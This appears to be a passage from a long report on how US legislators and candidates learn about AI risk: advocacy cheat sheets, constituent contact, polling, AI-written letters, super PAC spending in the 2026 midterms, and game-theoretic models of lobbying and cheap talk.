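- If a staffer objects that experts disagree, the suggested reply is that they disagree only about how large the risk is, between 10 and 50 percent, and how soon it will arrive. "Even the floor is 10%," it adds. In the AI Impacts survey of 2022, the typical machine learning researcher gave 5 percent, and many experts would go lower.
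- The sheet gives 64 percent as the level of support for prohibiting superintelligence through national security agencies. The number probably comes from a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. In that survey, 64 percent thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Some of them would therefore accept it eventually.
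- Another suggested reply is that AI's creators understand about 3 percent of how it works. The sheet gives no source, and it isn't clear how anyone could measure this.

A volunteer who gives up a day to visit a congressional office probably cares a lot, and the visit shows the office that. But if ten volunteers bring the same sheet to ten offices, Congress has heard only one argument. A staffer could find out what a visitor knows by asking about something the sheet doesn't cover, such as how a regulator would recognize superintelligence.

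The plan leaves no time for volunteers to describe their own experience. The sheet tells them to lead with the concerns of scientists and other well-known people, rather than with their own claims. The staffer could read those people's statements online, but only the volunteer can describe what AI has done to their job or their child's school.

Campaigners' phrases resemble what politicians say. One line on the cheat sheet is that a restaurant owner has more legal obligations than an AI developer. In September 2026, Greg Casar said in a statement from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders that advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". Campaigners have compared AI rules with food rules for years, so Casar didn't necessarily get the line from a volunteer. Serena Booth, who thinks it is a misconception that nobody meaningfully regulates AI, would probably object to both versions.

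Advocates have also tried to make more voters worried about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that some people in AI safety were trying to convince the public that superintelligence could end civilization, partly by sponsoring content on social media. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, decided that there was now plenty of research on the subject and that the field needed people to explain it. He appeared in a viral video with Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary that covers the threat. Sanders was therefore helping to shape public opinion about AI as well as hearing it. Environmental and health groups campaign in the same way, and their warnings are often right, but a member who gets many messages at once should find out whether somebody organized them.

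### Calls in autumn 2026

Calls about AI presumably increased after Coxon resigned in September 2026, but nobody seems to have published a count. Each office keeps its own tallies and has no duty to release them.

A sudden increase in calls sometimes becomes public. In February 2025, a memo to Senate staff noted that offices were getting more calls than usual as people reacted to President Trump's first weeks back in office. *Senate offices receive 'unusually high volume' of calls in Trump's first weeks* (Smyth, 2025) reported that callers heard busy signals and reached full voicemail boxes. No similar memo about AI has come to light. The 5 Calls scripts show that organizers wanted people to phone about AI, but not how many people did. The regulation script was still on the site in early November.

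Politicians' own explanations don't show what constituents told them. None of the members whom Solender quoted in September mentioned calls or letters from voters. They were reacting to what Coxon and other Anthropic employees had said. When Sanders introduced his ban on superintelligence, he argued that the American people and people around the world must determine humanity's future, but this was not a report of what voters had told him. Dave Min came closer to citing constituents in April, when he warned of "a revolution" over AI's effects on people in members' districts, but that was a prediction. Members may well have heard from many worried voters that autumn, but they didn't give this as their main reason for acting.

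### What polls and ballots show

Polls reach people who would never phone Congress. The newest result comes from the Republican polling firm Cygnal, whose founder, Brent Buchanan, discussed it a week after the November 2026 midterms. Only 1 percent of voters said AI had driven their vote, the lowest share for any option. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

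These answers are compatible, since a voter can choose a candidate because of prices or immigration and still want stricter rules for AI. The crackdown question also presupposed that Democrats should crack down on somebody, which may have raised the numbers for every industry on the list. Mills gives neither the sample size nor the exact wording, so the result deserves some caution.

Earlier polls come with more detail, though they predate the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation:

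| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel more concerned or more excited? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Should AI safety and security be subject to rules and regulations? | 97% agreed |

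The Gallup figure of 97 percent, which also appears on the volunteers' cheat sheet, is less useful than it looks because it mostly reflects how easy the question was to agree with. Nearly everyone in Congress could agree that AI should be subject to some rules, including members who want to override state laws and members who want to ban superintelligence.

Politicians can learn more from local votes on data centers, because voters had to choose between specific outcomes. In November 2026, opponents of data center development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Opponents are more likely to force a vote where they expect to win, so these places were not a random sample. Still, a politician who represents one of them would have good reason to think voters there did not want a data center nearby.

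People can oppose a data center because of noise, water or power bills, so those votes don't necessarily show fear of superintelligence. Even ControlAI doesn't support data center moratoriums. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said at the same event as Buchanan that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing. He said they felt that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, which a staffer would find hard to categorize in the database.

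### How well staffers know their voters

Good information about voters doesn't help if staffers ignore it. In their 2016 survey, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked the same 101 senior staffers to guess what share of people in their member's district or state supported each of five policies, such as a higher minimum wage and limits on carbon emissions. They then compared the guesses with local estimates based on large national polls.

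The staffers were poor at estimating constituents' support for all five policies, although more than 80 percent said that constituents' views mattered a lot in their advice. Ninety-one percent underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 percent underestimated support for limits on carbon emissions. Every Democratic staffer underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, while nearly every Republican staffer overestimated it. Staffers with long experience in Congress were no more accurate than new ones.

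Staffers' own opinions explained part of the error, because people tend to assume that others agree with them. Staffers who relied more on business and conservative groups also guessed less accurately, but this is only a correlation. Most of the business groups in the study were also conservative, so the researchers couldn't separate the two influences.

In the letter experiment, 62 percent of staffers who imagined letters from employees of a large local company considered them at least somewhat representative of the district. Only 34 percent said so of letters from ordinary constituents, and 29 percent of letters from members of a citizens' group. This suggests that a company building a data center could make support for it look wider to staffers by asking its workers to write. Each group had only 17 to 36 staffers, so the percentages are rough.

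Fewer than one in ten of the invited staffers took part, although those who did resembled senior staffers overall fairly closely. None of the five policies concerned AI, and nobody seems to have repeated the study for it. Staffers might guess constituents' views on AI even less accurately, because the parties haven't settled into familiar positions that would help them guess. They may assume that most of the district shares their own reaction to talk of extinction, whether they find it silly or frightening.

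### When legislators see a poll of their own district

Politicians sometimes act on better information about what their constituents want. In 2008, New Mexico's governor called a special session of the legislature to consider spending proposals. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion than those who didn't receive the results.

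The results went to randomly chosen legislators, so the information itself very likely changed votes, though the size of the effect is disputed. Legislators may have passed the results on to colleagues, which would shrink the measured difference between the two groups. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2014) tried to account for this and estimated that the full effect was nearly twice as large. Coppock (2016) later found a coding error in that analysis, so the larger estimate is not safe to quote.

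A similar experiment on AI would be worth running, ideally with questions about particular bills. But members of Congress may be harder to influence than New Mexico's legislators. The staffers Henderson and colleagues interviewed said their offices rarely poll constituents on policy, partly because of the cost, and other research suggests that staffers take little interest in polls even when they are free. New Mexico's legislators also received results about an upcoming vote, which House members don't get from a national poll on whether people worry about AI.

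Voters in New Mexico were also judging how to spend public money, which they could do without specialist knowledge. A member could learn from a district poll whether voters would accept slower AI progress in return for more testing, but not whether the tests would catch a dangerous model.

### Letters written by AI

AI also makes it harder to know whether a voter wrote a letter. Political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested this in 2020 with GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model. According to their Brookings article, student assistants wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues, including guns, taxes and health care. The researchers then gave these letters to GPT-3 as examples, and it wrote more.

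The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* describes an experiment in which researchers sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators. Students wrote half of the emails and GPT-3 wrote the other half. Legislators replied to 17.3 percent of the student-written emails and 15.4 percent of the GPT-3 ones, and on three of the six issues the reply rates did not differ.

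These figures come from Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. The headline slightly overstates the findings, because a legislator's office might suspect that a machine wrote a letter and still reply politely in case it came from a real voter. But the small gap does show that offices weren't filtering out many machine-written letters. The figures were published in 2023, but the letters were sent before ChatGPT existed.

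GPT-3's writing was stiff and often drifted off the point. The best models of late 2026 write far better, so a repeat of the experiment would probably find no gap. More importantly, these models undermine staffers' practice of giving more weight to letters that differ in wording, which they do because each one used to take somebody time to write. An advocacy group can now give every supporter a different letter, with the name of the right town and a believable story about a power bill. Someone with no supporters could send similar letters from invented constituents.

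A voter who uses a chatbot to tidy up a true account of losing a job may also sound like part of a campaign, and a staffer who has been fooled a few times may stop believing such accounts. In *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) are studying this kind of effect, including what happens when people know that AI may have drafted a message.

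Offices can check some letters by comparing the name and address with voter records, which some of their databases already include, or by phoning the writer to ask a question. They can also rely more on visits and town halls, which are much harder to fake. But this would favor people who have free time and live near an office, and Neblo points out that income, race and isolation already affect who takes part.

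Congress is also starting to use AI to handle messages from constituents. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Hackathon Report 2024* (2025) includes a proposal to use it to combine voters' emails, calls and social media posts so that offices can respond more efficiently. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that House and Senate rules on AI are few, poorly understood and seldom enforced, so each office largely decides for itself how to use it. Good software might pick out an unusual personal account that a hurried intern would have tallied as one more call in favor. It might also just tally the account, and send a reply that no one in the office has read.

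## How candidates learn about AI during campaigns

A challenger for Congress gets little of the technical help that a sitting member has. A challenger has no committee staffers to ask, and the Congressional Research Service answers questions only for Congress. Challengers don't get classified briefings either, though by custom the major parties' presidential nominees do. Members running for re-election keep access to all these sources, but congressional rules forbid them to use official staff or money for campaigning.

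Candidates talk constantly to donors, party officials, pollsters and interest groups, most of whom want something from them. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *Voter Guide*, most candidates "haven't had the bandwidth to understand how AI works". The center has a reason to say this, since it produces a guide for campaigns, but the claim is plausible because a House campaign may have only one policy aide, or none, and candidates in close races often spend hours a day asking for money.

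### Volunteers and lab employees

Campaigns get much of their policy advice from volunteers, such as professors, former congressional aides and friends of the candidate. These volunteers write memos and help the candidate prepare for debates. They may hope to see one of their ideas in the platform or to get a job if the candidate wins.

Employees of frontier labs can volunteer for campaigns too, and can explain model behavior better than most people can. They can donate up to $3,500 to a candidate per election in the 2025–26 cycle. Campaigns must report the employer of anyone who gives more than $200, so outsiders can look up which candidates a lab's staff have donated to.

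Nobody has to report what these donors and volunteers tell candidates. Federal lobbying reports cover contacts with officials, which excludes challengers who hold no federal office. A researcher could spend an evening explaining loss of control over AI to a future senator without leaving any public record. It is therefore unclear whether candidates learn most of what they know about AI this way or hardly any of it.

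Anthropic wants to do this kind of work on a larger scale before the 2028 presidential election. *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company is hiring someone to "offer AI policy education to candidates and their advisors on equal terms" in both parties. According to the job description, Anthropic wants every serious candidate to understand the technology "and the case for governing it well". The same team will run the company's political funding program, so candidates will know that the people teaching them also help decide where Anthropic's political money goes.

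Bruce Freed, who heads the Center for Political Accountability, told Forlini he had not seen a company set up such a formal program before. He thought it was meant to shape or stave off regulation. Shaping it seems more likely, since Anthropic has asked for federal rules and drafted some of its own.

### Questionnaires

Advocacy groups send candidates questionnaires to find out where they stand and get them to commit to something in writing. The Center for AI Policy ran a small pilot of this in 2024. It endorsed Caroline Gleich, a Democrat running for the Senate in Utah, and Tom Kean Jr. after both took part.

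A much richer group, the nonprofit Public First Action, took up the idea for the 2026 midterms. It supports AI safeguards and has ties to several super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reported in February that the group would question candidates for the House, Senate, governor and attorney general about transparency, protecting children, effects on workers, national security, whistleblowers, and how to divide AI policy between Washington and the states. Axios did not list superintelligence among the topics.

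Questionnaires mainly give the group information about the candidate. The candidate also learns which issues the group considers important and can often guess the answer it wants. Filling one in may prompt a campaign to read about whistleblower protection for the first time, but an aide can also copy a safe answer from another campaign. Under federal election rules, asking candidates about policy does not count as coordination as long as the group and the candidate don't discuss the campaign's plans or needs.

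The Center for Humane Technology gives voters five questions to ask candidates and tips for assessing the answers. Candidates who are asked these questions at a town hall have to answer themselves instead of leaving it to an aide.

### Party advice and polling memos

Party committees give candidates talking points, research on opponents and advice on which subjects to avoid. The committees want to win seats, so their advice on AI is probably about what voters will tolerate. They normally keep this material private, and neither party seems to have published a briefing on AI risk for its candidates.

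Pollsters' memos are easier to find when an advocacy group pays for the poll. The AI Policy Institute wants public oversight to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence. In February 2026, it surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states with Senate races that year. It published the results as *New Polling*, under a headline about battleground voters wanting AI guardrails. Campaigns get an expensive poll for free, and the institute hopes candidates will conclude that supporting regulation is politically safe.

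The institute also published its full results, so a campaign can check how the questions were worded. Candidates can't check this in rivals' private polls, and reporters can't check it in the memos that candidates commission.

### The two super PAC networks

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. The network has one arm for each party, and the Republican arm is called American Mission.

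Former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, created the rival Public First network, according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. Its Republican arm is Defending Our Values, and its Democratic arm is Jobs and Democracy. According to Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Anthropic has given millions to Public First Action on condition that the money does not go toward elections, and Dario Amodei has personally donated $1 million to the network. The condition limits Anthropic's influence on elections less than it appears to, because a nonprofit that gets money for public education may be able to spend its other donations on campaigns.

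Those other donors are hard to identify. Super PACs must name their donors, but Public First Action, which can give money to them, doesn't. Carson said its donors included employees of OpenAI and Google, according to a story on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. That would mean some OpenAI staff are paying to oppose a network that their company's president helps fund.

According to the same story, the two networks disagree less on policy than their fight suggests. Both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online. They differ most over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws, though their positions on that aren't complete opposites.

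Meta set up separate super PACs, mainly for state politics. It put $45 million into one that fights state AI bills and was putting $65 million into two more, one for each party, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

### Where the money went

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White that Stan cites. In April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but it finished with just over $20 million. The announced total may have included pledges, and the $79 million excludes races for state office, such as the Florida governor's race, where the network had planned to spend $5 million.

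The two main AI super PAC networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, by Sledge's count. They then became cautious. In late October, Sledge found that contested general elections had received only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on races for safe seats.

The table shows some races where the outcome was in doubt. The figures come from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and the Guardrails Alliance campaigns for stronger rules.

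| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1–4.8 million (counts differ) for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost to Abdul El-Sayed |
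| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost the general election |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel |

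Neither network can claim much from these results. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and six of the seven losers in the table were Republicans. Most of them might have lost without any AI money in the race. Wins in safe seats are even weaker evidence of a network's influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency super PACs spread fairly small sums across races that their favored candidates are certain to win, which rewards loyalty and improves the PACs' success rate. Leading the Future's choice of races looks similar.

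### Alex Bores

Alex Bores knew more about AI than almost any other candidate in 2026. He is a computer scientist who left the data analysis company Palantir over its contracts with the immigration agency ICE, according to the Maxwell School's *Ekbia Weighs In on the Rise in Election-Related Activities* (2026). In the New York State Assembly he sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

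His training and his work on that law are the obvious sources of his views on AI, but he doesn't seem to have credited any particular adviser or event. He left Palantir over immigration enforcement, which doesn't explain his worry about frontier models.

When Bores ran for an open House seat in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its main target. The Verge Today reported that Bores and his campaign repeatedly said they had never planned to center the race on AI safety, and that the super PACs had pushed the AI safety label onto him. Donors on both sides therefore helped decide what voters heard about Bores, who didn't need either side to teach him about AI.

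Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him. Lasher may have won partly because the retiring congressman backed him and a super PAC funded by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future will likely still face a critic in Congress after spending $8.1 million against Bores.

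### Abdul El-Sayed

Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won Michigan's Senate race, is an epidemiologist with no comparable background in computing. He made AI much more central to his campaign and said more about where his concerns came from.

In June 2026, Abdul El-Sayed was already calling for public ownership of AI and warning of "human demise" (Gibbons, 2026, *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI*). In July he told CNBC that AI and data centers came up at every campaign stop (*AI, data center fears could be key in Michigan Democratic Senate primary*, 2026). The day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, El-Sayed called for a pause in advanced AI development. "You might have woken up like me to this tweet," he said in a video quoted in Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause*.

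Two days later, El-Sayed spoke at Michigan State University, where he said students wanted limits on AI, according to *El-Sayed says students want restrictions on 'existential risk' of AI* (Roth, 2026). His October policy paper, *AI Under Control* (Avachat, 2026), opens with news reports of security breaches, starting with the attack on Hugging Face.

By his own account, El-Sayed learned from voters, a lab employee's post and the press. He had voiced his fear of catastrophe three months earlier, so it can't have come from Coxon, but Coxon probably prompted his call for a pause. Crediting voters rather than donors or advisers makes a position sound popular, which gives candidates a reason to do it. El-Sayed may have had private advice that he never mentioned.

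Any voter could have read the same post and articles. This reading gave El-Sayed good grounds for concern, but little help in designing the cabinet-level AI agency and the ban on superintelligence he proposed. Bores could have judged more of the technical claims himself.

### Learning what a position costs

A super PAC can change a candidate's position without teaching the candidate anything about AI. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future and Public First spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races on TV and digital ads that largely avoided the subject of AI. A rival watching the campaign against Bores could learn that sponsoring an AI law might attract $8 million in attacks, but would not learn whether the law was a good idea.

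According to Newsday, Bores warned during the race that the spending would deter other state lawmakers and members of Congress. In September, a critic quoted by Common Dreams (2026) said that candidates were avoiding AI for fear of attack ads. Evidence for this is thin because candidates who fear a super PAC are unlikely to say so. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found that most potential Democratic presidential candidates had not backed even a pause on data centers. They may have feared super PAC spending, thought a pause was a mistake, or wanted the construction jobs.

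Public First also uses rewards and punishments. It ran a $600,000 campaign against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who had watched government researchers demonstrate jailbroken models in April and came away talking about nuclear bombs. Whatever its flaws, the demonstration taught Evans something about AI, while other Republicans could learn from the campaign only that they might be targeted next.

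The threat from Leading the Future probably looks weaker since November. White argues that the crypto PACs' leverage in Congress comes largely from lawmakers' fear, which heavy losses reduce. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Hardly anyone in Cygnal's post-election poll said AI had driven their vote, so the poll gives little support to the opposite lesson politicians could now draw, that attacking AI companies wins elections.

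## How a source's interests shape what politicians hear

Most people who tell politicians about AI risk want something from them, such as lighter or stricter rules. Politicians know this and discount what they hear, often without knowing how much they should. Economists have worked out how much a listener can still learn from such a source, and political scientists have tested some of the ways interest groups get politicians to listen.

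### A worked example of cheap talk

Cheap talk means statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up and that the listener can't verify. A lab executive who tells a senator that a new model is safe, without showing test records, is offering cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a well-informed speaker who advises a decision maker with somewhat different aims. They showed that the speaker can credibly report only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and can convey more when their interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected mistakes in the proof, but the theorem was correct.

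Suppose a politician in Congress has to choose how strict an AI safety rule should be, from 0 (no rule) to 1 (the strictest rule anyone proposes). The right strictness depends on how dangerous the models are. A lab knows the right value, but the politician considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The politician's loss is the square of the gap between the chosen rule and the right one, so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as an error of 0.1. The lab wants a rule 0.1 laxer than the right one, and its loss is the square of the gap between the chosen rule and the rule it wants.

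With no advice, the politician does best to choose 0.5. The expected loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083.

The lab can't simply report the right value. If the politician believed the lab, it would say 0.5 when it knew the right value was 0.6, and get exactly the rule it wanted. A politician who expected this would add 0.1 to whatever the lab said. The lab would then say 0.4, and so on until the politician could learn nothing from the number.

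A vaguer statement can be credible. Let the lab say only whether the right value is below or above a cutoff, c. If the politician believes the lab, the best response to "below c" is the middle of that range, c/2, and the best response to "above c" is (1 + c)/2. The lab will tell the truth on both sides of the cutoff only if, when the right value is exactly c, it likes both rules equally. The rule it wants in that case, c − 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between them:

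c − 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 0.25

Solving this gives c = 0.7. The politician chooses 0.35 after hearing "below 0.7" and 0.85 after hearing "above 0.7". A lab that knows the right value is 0.65 wants a rule of 0.55, which is closer to 0.35 than to 0.85, so it truthfully says "below 0.7". If the right value is 0.75, the lab wants 0.65, which is closer to 0.85, so it truthfully says "above 0.7".

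A range of width w adds w³/12 to the politician's expected loss, so the total is now (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, or about 0.031. Listening to a biased source has cut the politician's expected loss by more than 60 percent.

The lab can't do better by offering three ranges. Under the same condition, each range is shorter than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4, so three ranges would need a total length of more than 1.2, and the scale is only 1 long. With two ranges and a bias of b, the cutoff is 0.5 + 2b. When the bias reaches 0.25, the cutoff reaches 1, so the upper range disappears and the lab can convey nothing.

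This distrust also hurts the lab. Its expected loss is about 0.041, but would be only 0.01 if the politician could trust it to report the exact value. An honest lab therefore has a selfish reason to want someone to check its claims.

"Above 0.7" is also more informative than "below 0.7", because it leaves a range 0.3 wide instead of 0.7. A lab that wants lax rules is therefore most informative when it admits that a strict rule is needed. If the lab instead wants a rule 0.1 stricter than the right one, perhaps because a stricter rule would hurt smaller rivals, the cutoff moves to 0.3 and the lab's reassurances become more precise than its warnings. So a politician who hears a lab warn of disaster has to know whether the lab favors lax or strict rules before deciding how much to believe, and people disagree about which it favors.

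Real politicians also don't know the size of the bias, and real labs don't know the right value. The example shows how interests limit communication, but a senator can't use it to estimate how biased Anthropic or OpenAI is.

### When the lab can prove what it says

The economics paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a situation that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analyzed in 1981, in which a source can withhold information but can't lie about it. A lab might be in this position if it could hand over test records that nobody could fake.

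Suppose a lab's records prove how strict a rule it needs. A lab whose records show 0.2 will hand them over, because otherwise the politician might think it needs a much stricter rule. Once the safest labs have done this, the politician will assume that the silent ones are worse than average. A lab at 0.5 will then want to show its records too, and so on until only the lab with the worst records has nothing to gain. The politician can therefore assume that a silent lab has the worst records, and learn how strict a rule each lab needs.

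A lab's refusal to share records suggests bad news only if the politician knows that the records exist and that the lab could safely share them. OpenAI's refusal to publish every log from the Hugging Face attack, for example, did not necessarily mean it was hiding something damaging, because the logs might have helped attackers. If a lab may never have run a test, its silence about the result is even weaker evidence. Staffers must also be able to interpret the records, and most can't.

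### When an opponent speaks too

A politician can also compare the lab's claims with those of someone who wants the opposite. Suppose an advocacy group also knows the right value but wants a rule 0.1 stricter than that. The politician asks both at once, without letting them confer, and uses their answer if they agree.

If the lab says the right value is 0.5 and the group says 0.6, at least one of them is lying, and the politician can respond by setting the rule at 0.75. If the right value is 0.6, the lab lied. It wanted 0.5, so honesty would have left the rule 0.1 too strict for it, and lying made the rule 0.25 too strict. If the right value is 0.5, the group lied. It wanted 0.6, so honesty would have left the rule 0.1 too lax for it, and lying made the rule 0.15 too strict. Neither gains from lying when it expects the other to be honest, so in theory the politician can learn the exact value.

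In practice, a senator can't punish a lab and an advocacy group with a rule neither wants every time they disagree, because honest people often disagree about AI. The larger problem is that the advocacy group doesn't know what the lab knows. An opponent is most useful when it can supply a fact the lab left out, but outsiders seldom have access to unreleased models.

Some AI debates come closer to the example. Bloomberg Government found that the Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, rivaling Nvidia, and that a songwriters' and publishers' society paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did. These groups own music that AI companies would like to train on, know their own business well, and have the money to contradict the companies. Congress therefore hears from two informed and well-funded sides about copyright, but those who challenge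 a lab on whether it can control its next model are mostly nonprofits and former employees.

### Helping legislators who already agree

Cheap talk matters when a politician is undecided, but research has found that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) tries to explain this pattern, which would be strange if lobbyists were mainly trying to change minds.

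The evidence that lobbyists buy votes is mixed. Hall and Deardorff cite one careful study which concluded that farm groups had bought votes by increasing their contributions by $180 during the debate on the 1985 farm bill and by $130 during the 1990 debate. They remark that legislators were practically giving their votes away at those prices. Legislators also meet with many nonprofits that have no campaign money to offer.

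Hall and Deardorff describe lobbying as a "legislative subsidy" to members who already want what the lobbyist wants. Influencing a law means drafting text, negotiating and persuading colleagues, and members don't have the time or staff to do this on every issue they care about. A lobbyist provides research, political intelligence and labor, which helps a member get more done on the issue without changing the member's views.

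For example, an office might care about both AI audits and rural hospitals and have 20 staff hours a week for them. If a lobbyist supplies a reliable comparison of audit rules, work that would have taken ten hours might take four. The office can then do more on audits without neglecting hospitals. Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant, because the help is worthless unless the office also does some work itself.

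This describes much of what happens with AI. Many of the staffers Orpheus met in 2023 asked for draft legislation. Anthropic sent its draft bill to offices already working on the subject, and a technology group flew aides to Austin, including lawyers for the House subcommittee that handles AI. In a working paper on trade policy, Serlin and You (2026) also say that a large body of evidence fits poorly with the idea that lobbyists trade favors for policy, and they present legislative subsidy as the alternative.

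A lobbyist's help with legislative work can change a law even if everything the lobbyist says is true and nobody changes their opinion. If the AI labs can help more offices than their critics can, members who agree with the labs will write more amendments and finish more bills. A survey of members' beliefs would not detect this effect. It would be better to compare how much work like-minded members do with and without outside help. Safety advocates also offer such help, for as long as their donors fund it.

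The theory assumes that legislators know what they want, and in this respect it fits AI less well. Many members have firm views on taxes or farm support but had never thought about loss of control before 2023, so persuasion probably matters more for AI than for older subjects. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, but they consider the conditions for it relatively uncommon.

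### What 17 experts said about company influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews about how companies influence US policy on general-purpose AI, held in January and February 2024. The interviewees were AI policy experts, mostly academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. One worked for Congress and another used to, but none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewers showed each expert a list of possible routes of influence and asked which ones mattered.

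| Route | How it works | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby at meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund researchers, hire them or give them computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts or release only favorable ones | 9 |
| Status | Policymakers defer to executives' expertise or fame | 7 |
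| Media capture | Companies influence news outlets through sponsorship and personal ties | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies give money, or favors such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Revolving door, relationship networks, group identity, private regulators, public relations | Companies use shared careers, loyalties and intermediaries | 3–6 each |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies delay the work of official bodies | 1 |
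| Information overload | Companies send more material than officials can assess | 1 |
| Private threats | Companies coerce officials | 0 |

A source can set the agenda without lying. Interviewees described companies saying that regulation would let China win, or presenting their own voluntary commitments as the natural starting point for a law. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details, where they have more data and can produce more of it. A congressional office may win a concession on how a test works without ever asking whether any decision should depend on the test.

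Moves between government and industry jobs are easier to trace. One interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer had become a policy executive at Microsoft, which was the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI Insight Forum.

These numbers show how often experts mentioned a route, not how well it works. Seventeen interviews with a non-random sample can't establish that agenda-setting is more effective than donations. The interviews predate the AI super PACs, so a repeat would probably find more than four people worried about campaign money.

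### When an office knows that visitors are donors

Donors usually support politicians who already agree with them, so a donor who gets a meeting might have got it without donating. Kalla and Broockman (2016) addressed this problem in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* by running an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical.

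In the summer of 2013, CREDO emailed the offices of 191 House members from one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill. It asked each office to meet about a dozen local members of the group, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The emails described the visitors as donors to 64 randomly chosen offices and as constituents to the other 127. They didn't say whom the donors had given money to.

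| Most senior person the visitors met | Office heard "constituents" | Office heard "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior staffer or the member | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Offices that knew about the donations granted only slightly more meetings than the others, a difference that could easily be chance, but they offered access to much more senior people. Eight of these 64 offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127. These counts are small, but a gap this large would very rarely arise by chance.

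The seniority of the listener matters a lot to someone with a warning about AI. Generalist staffers hear most such warnings first, and someone known as a donor is more likely to get past them. This could benefit a safety group with wealthy supporters as well as a lab's employees.

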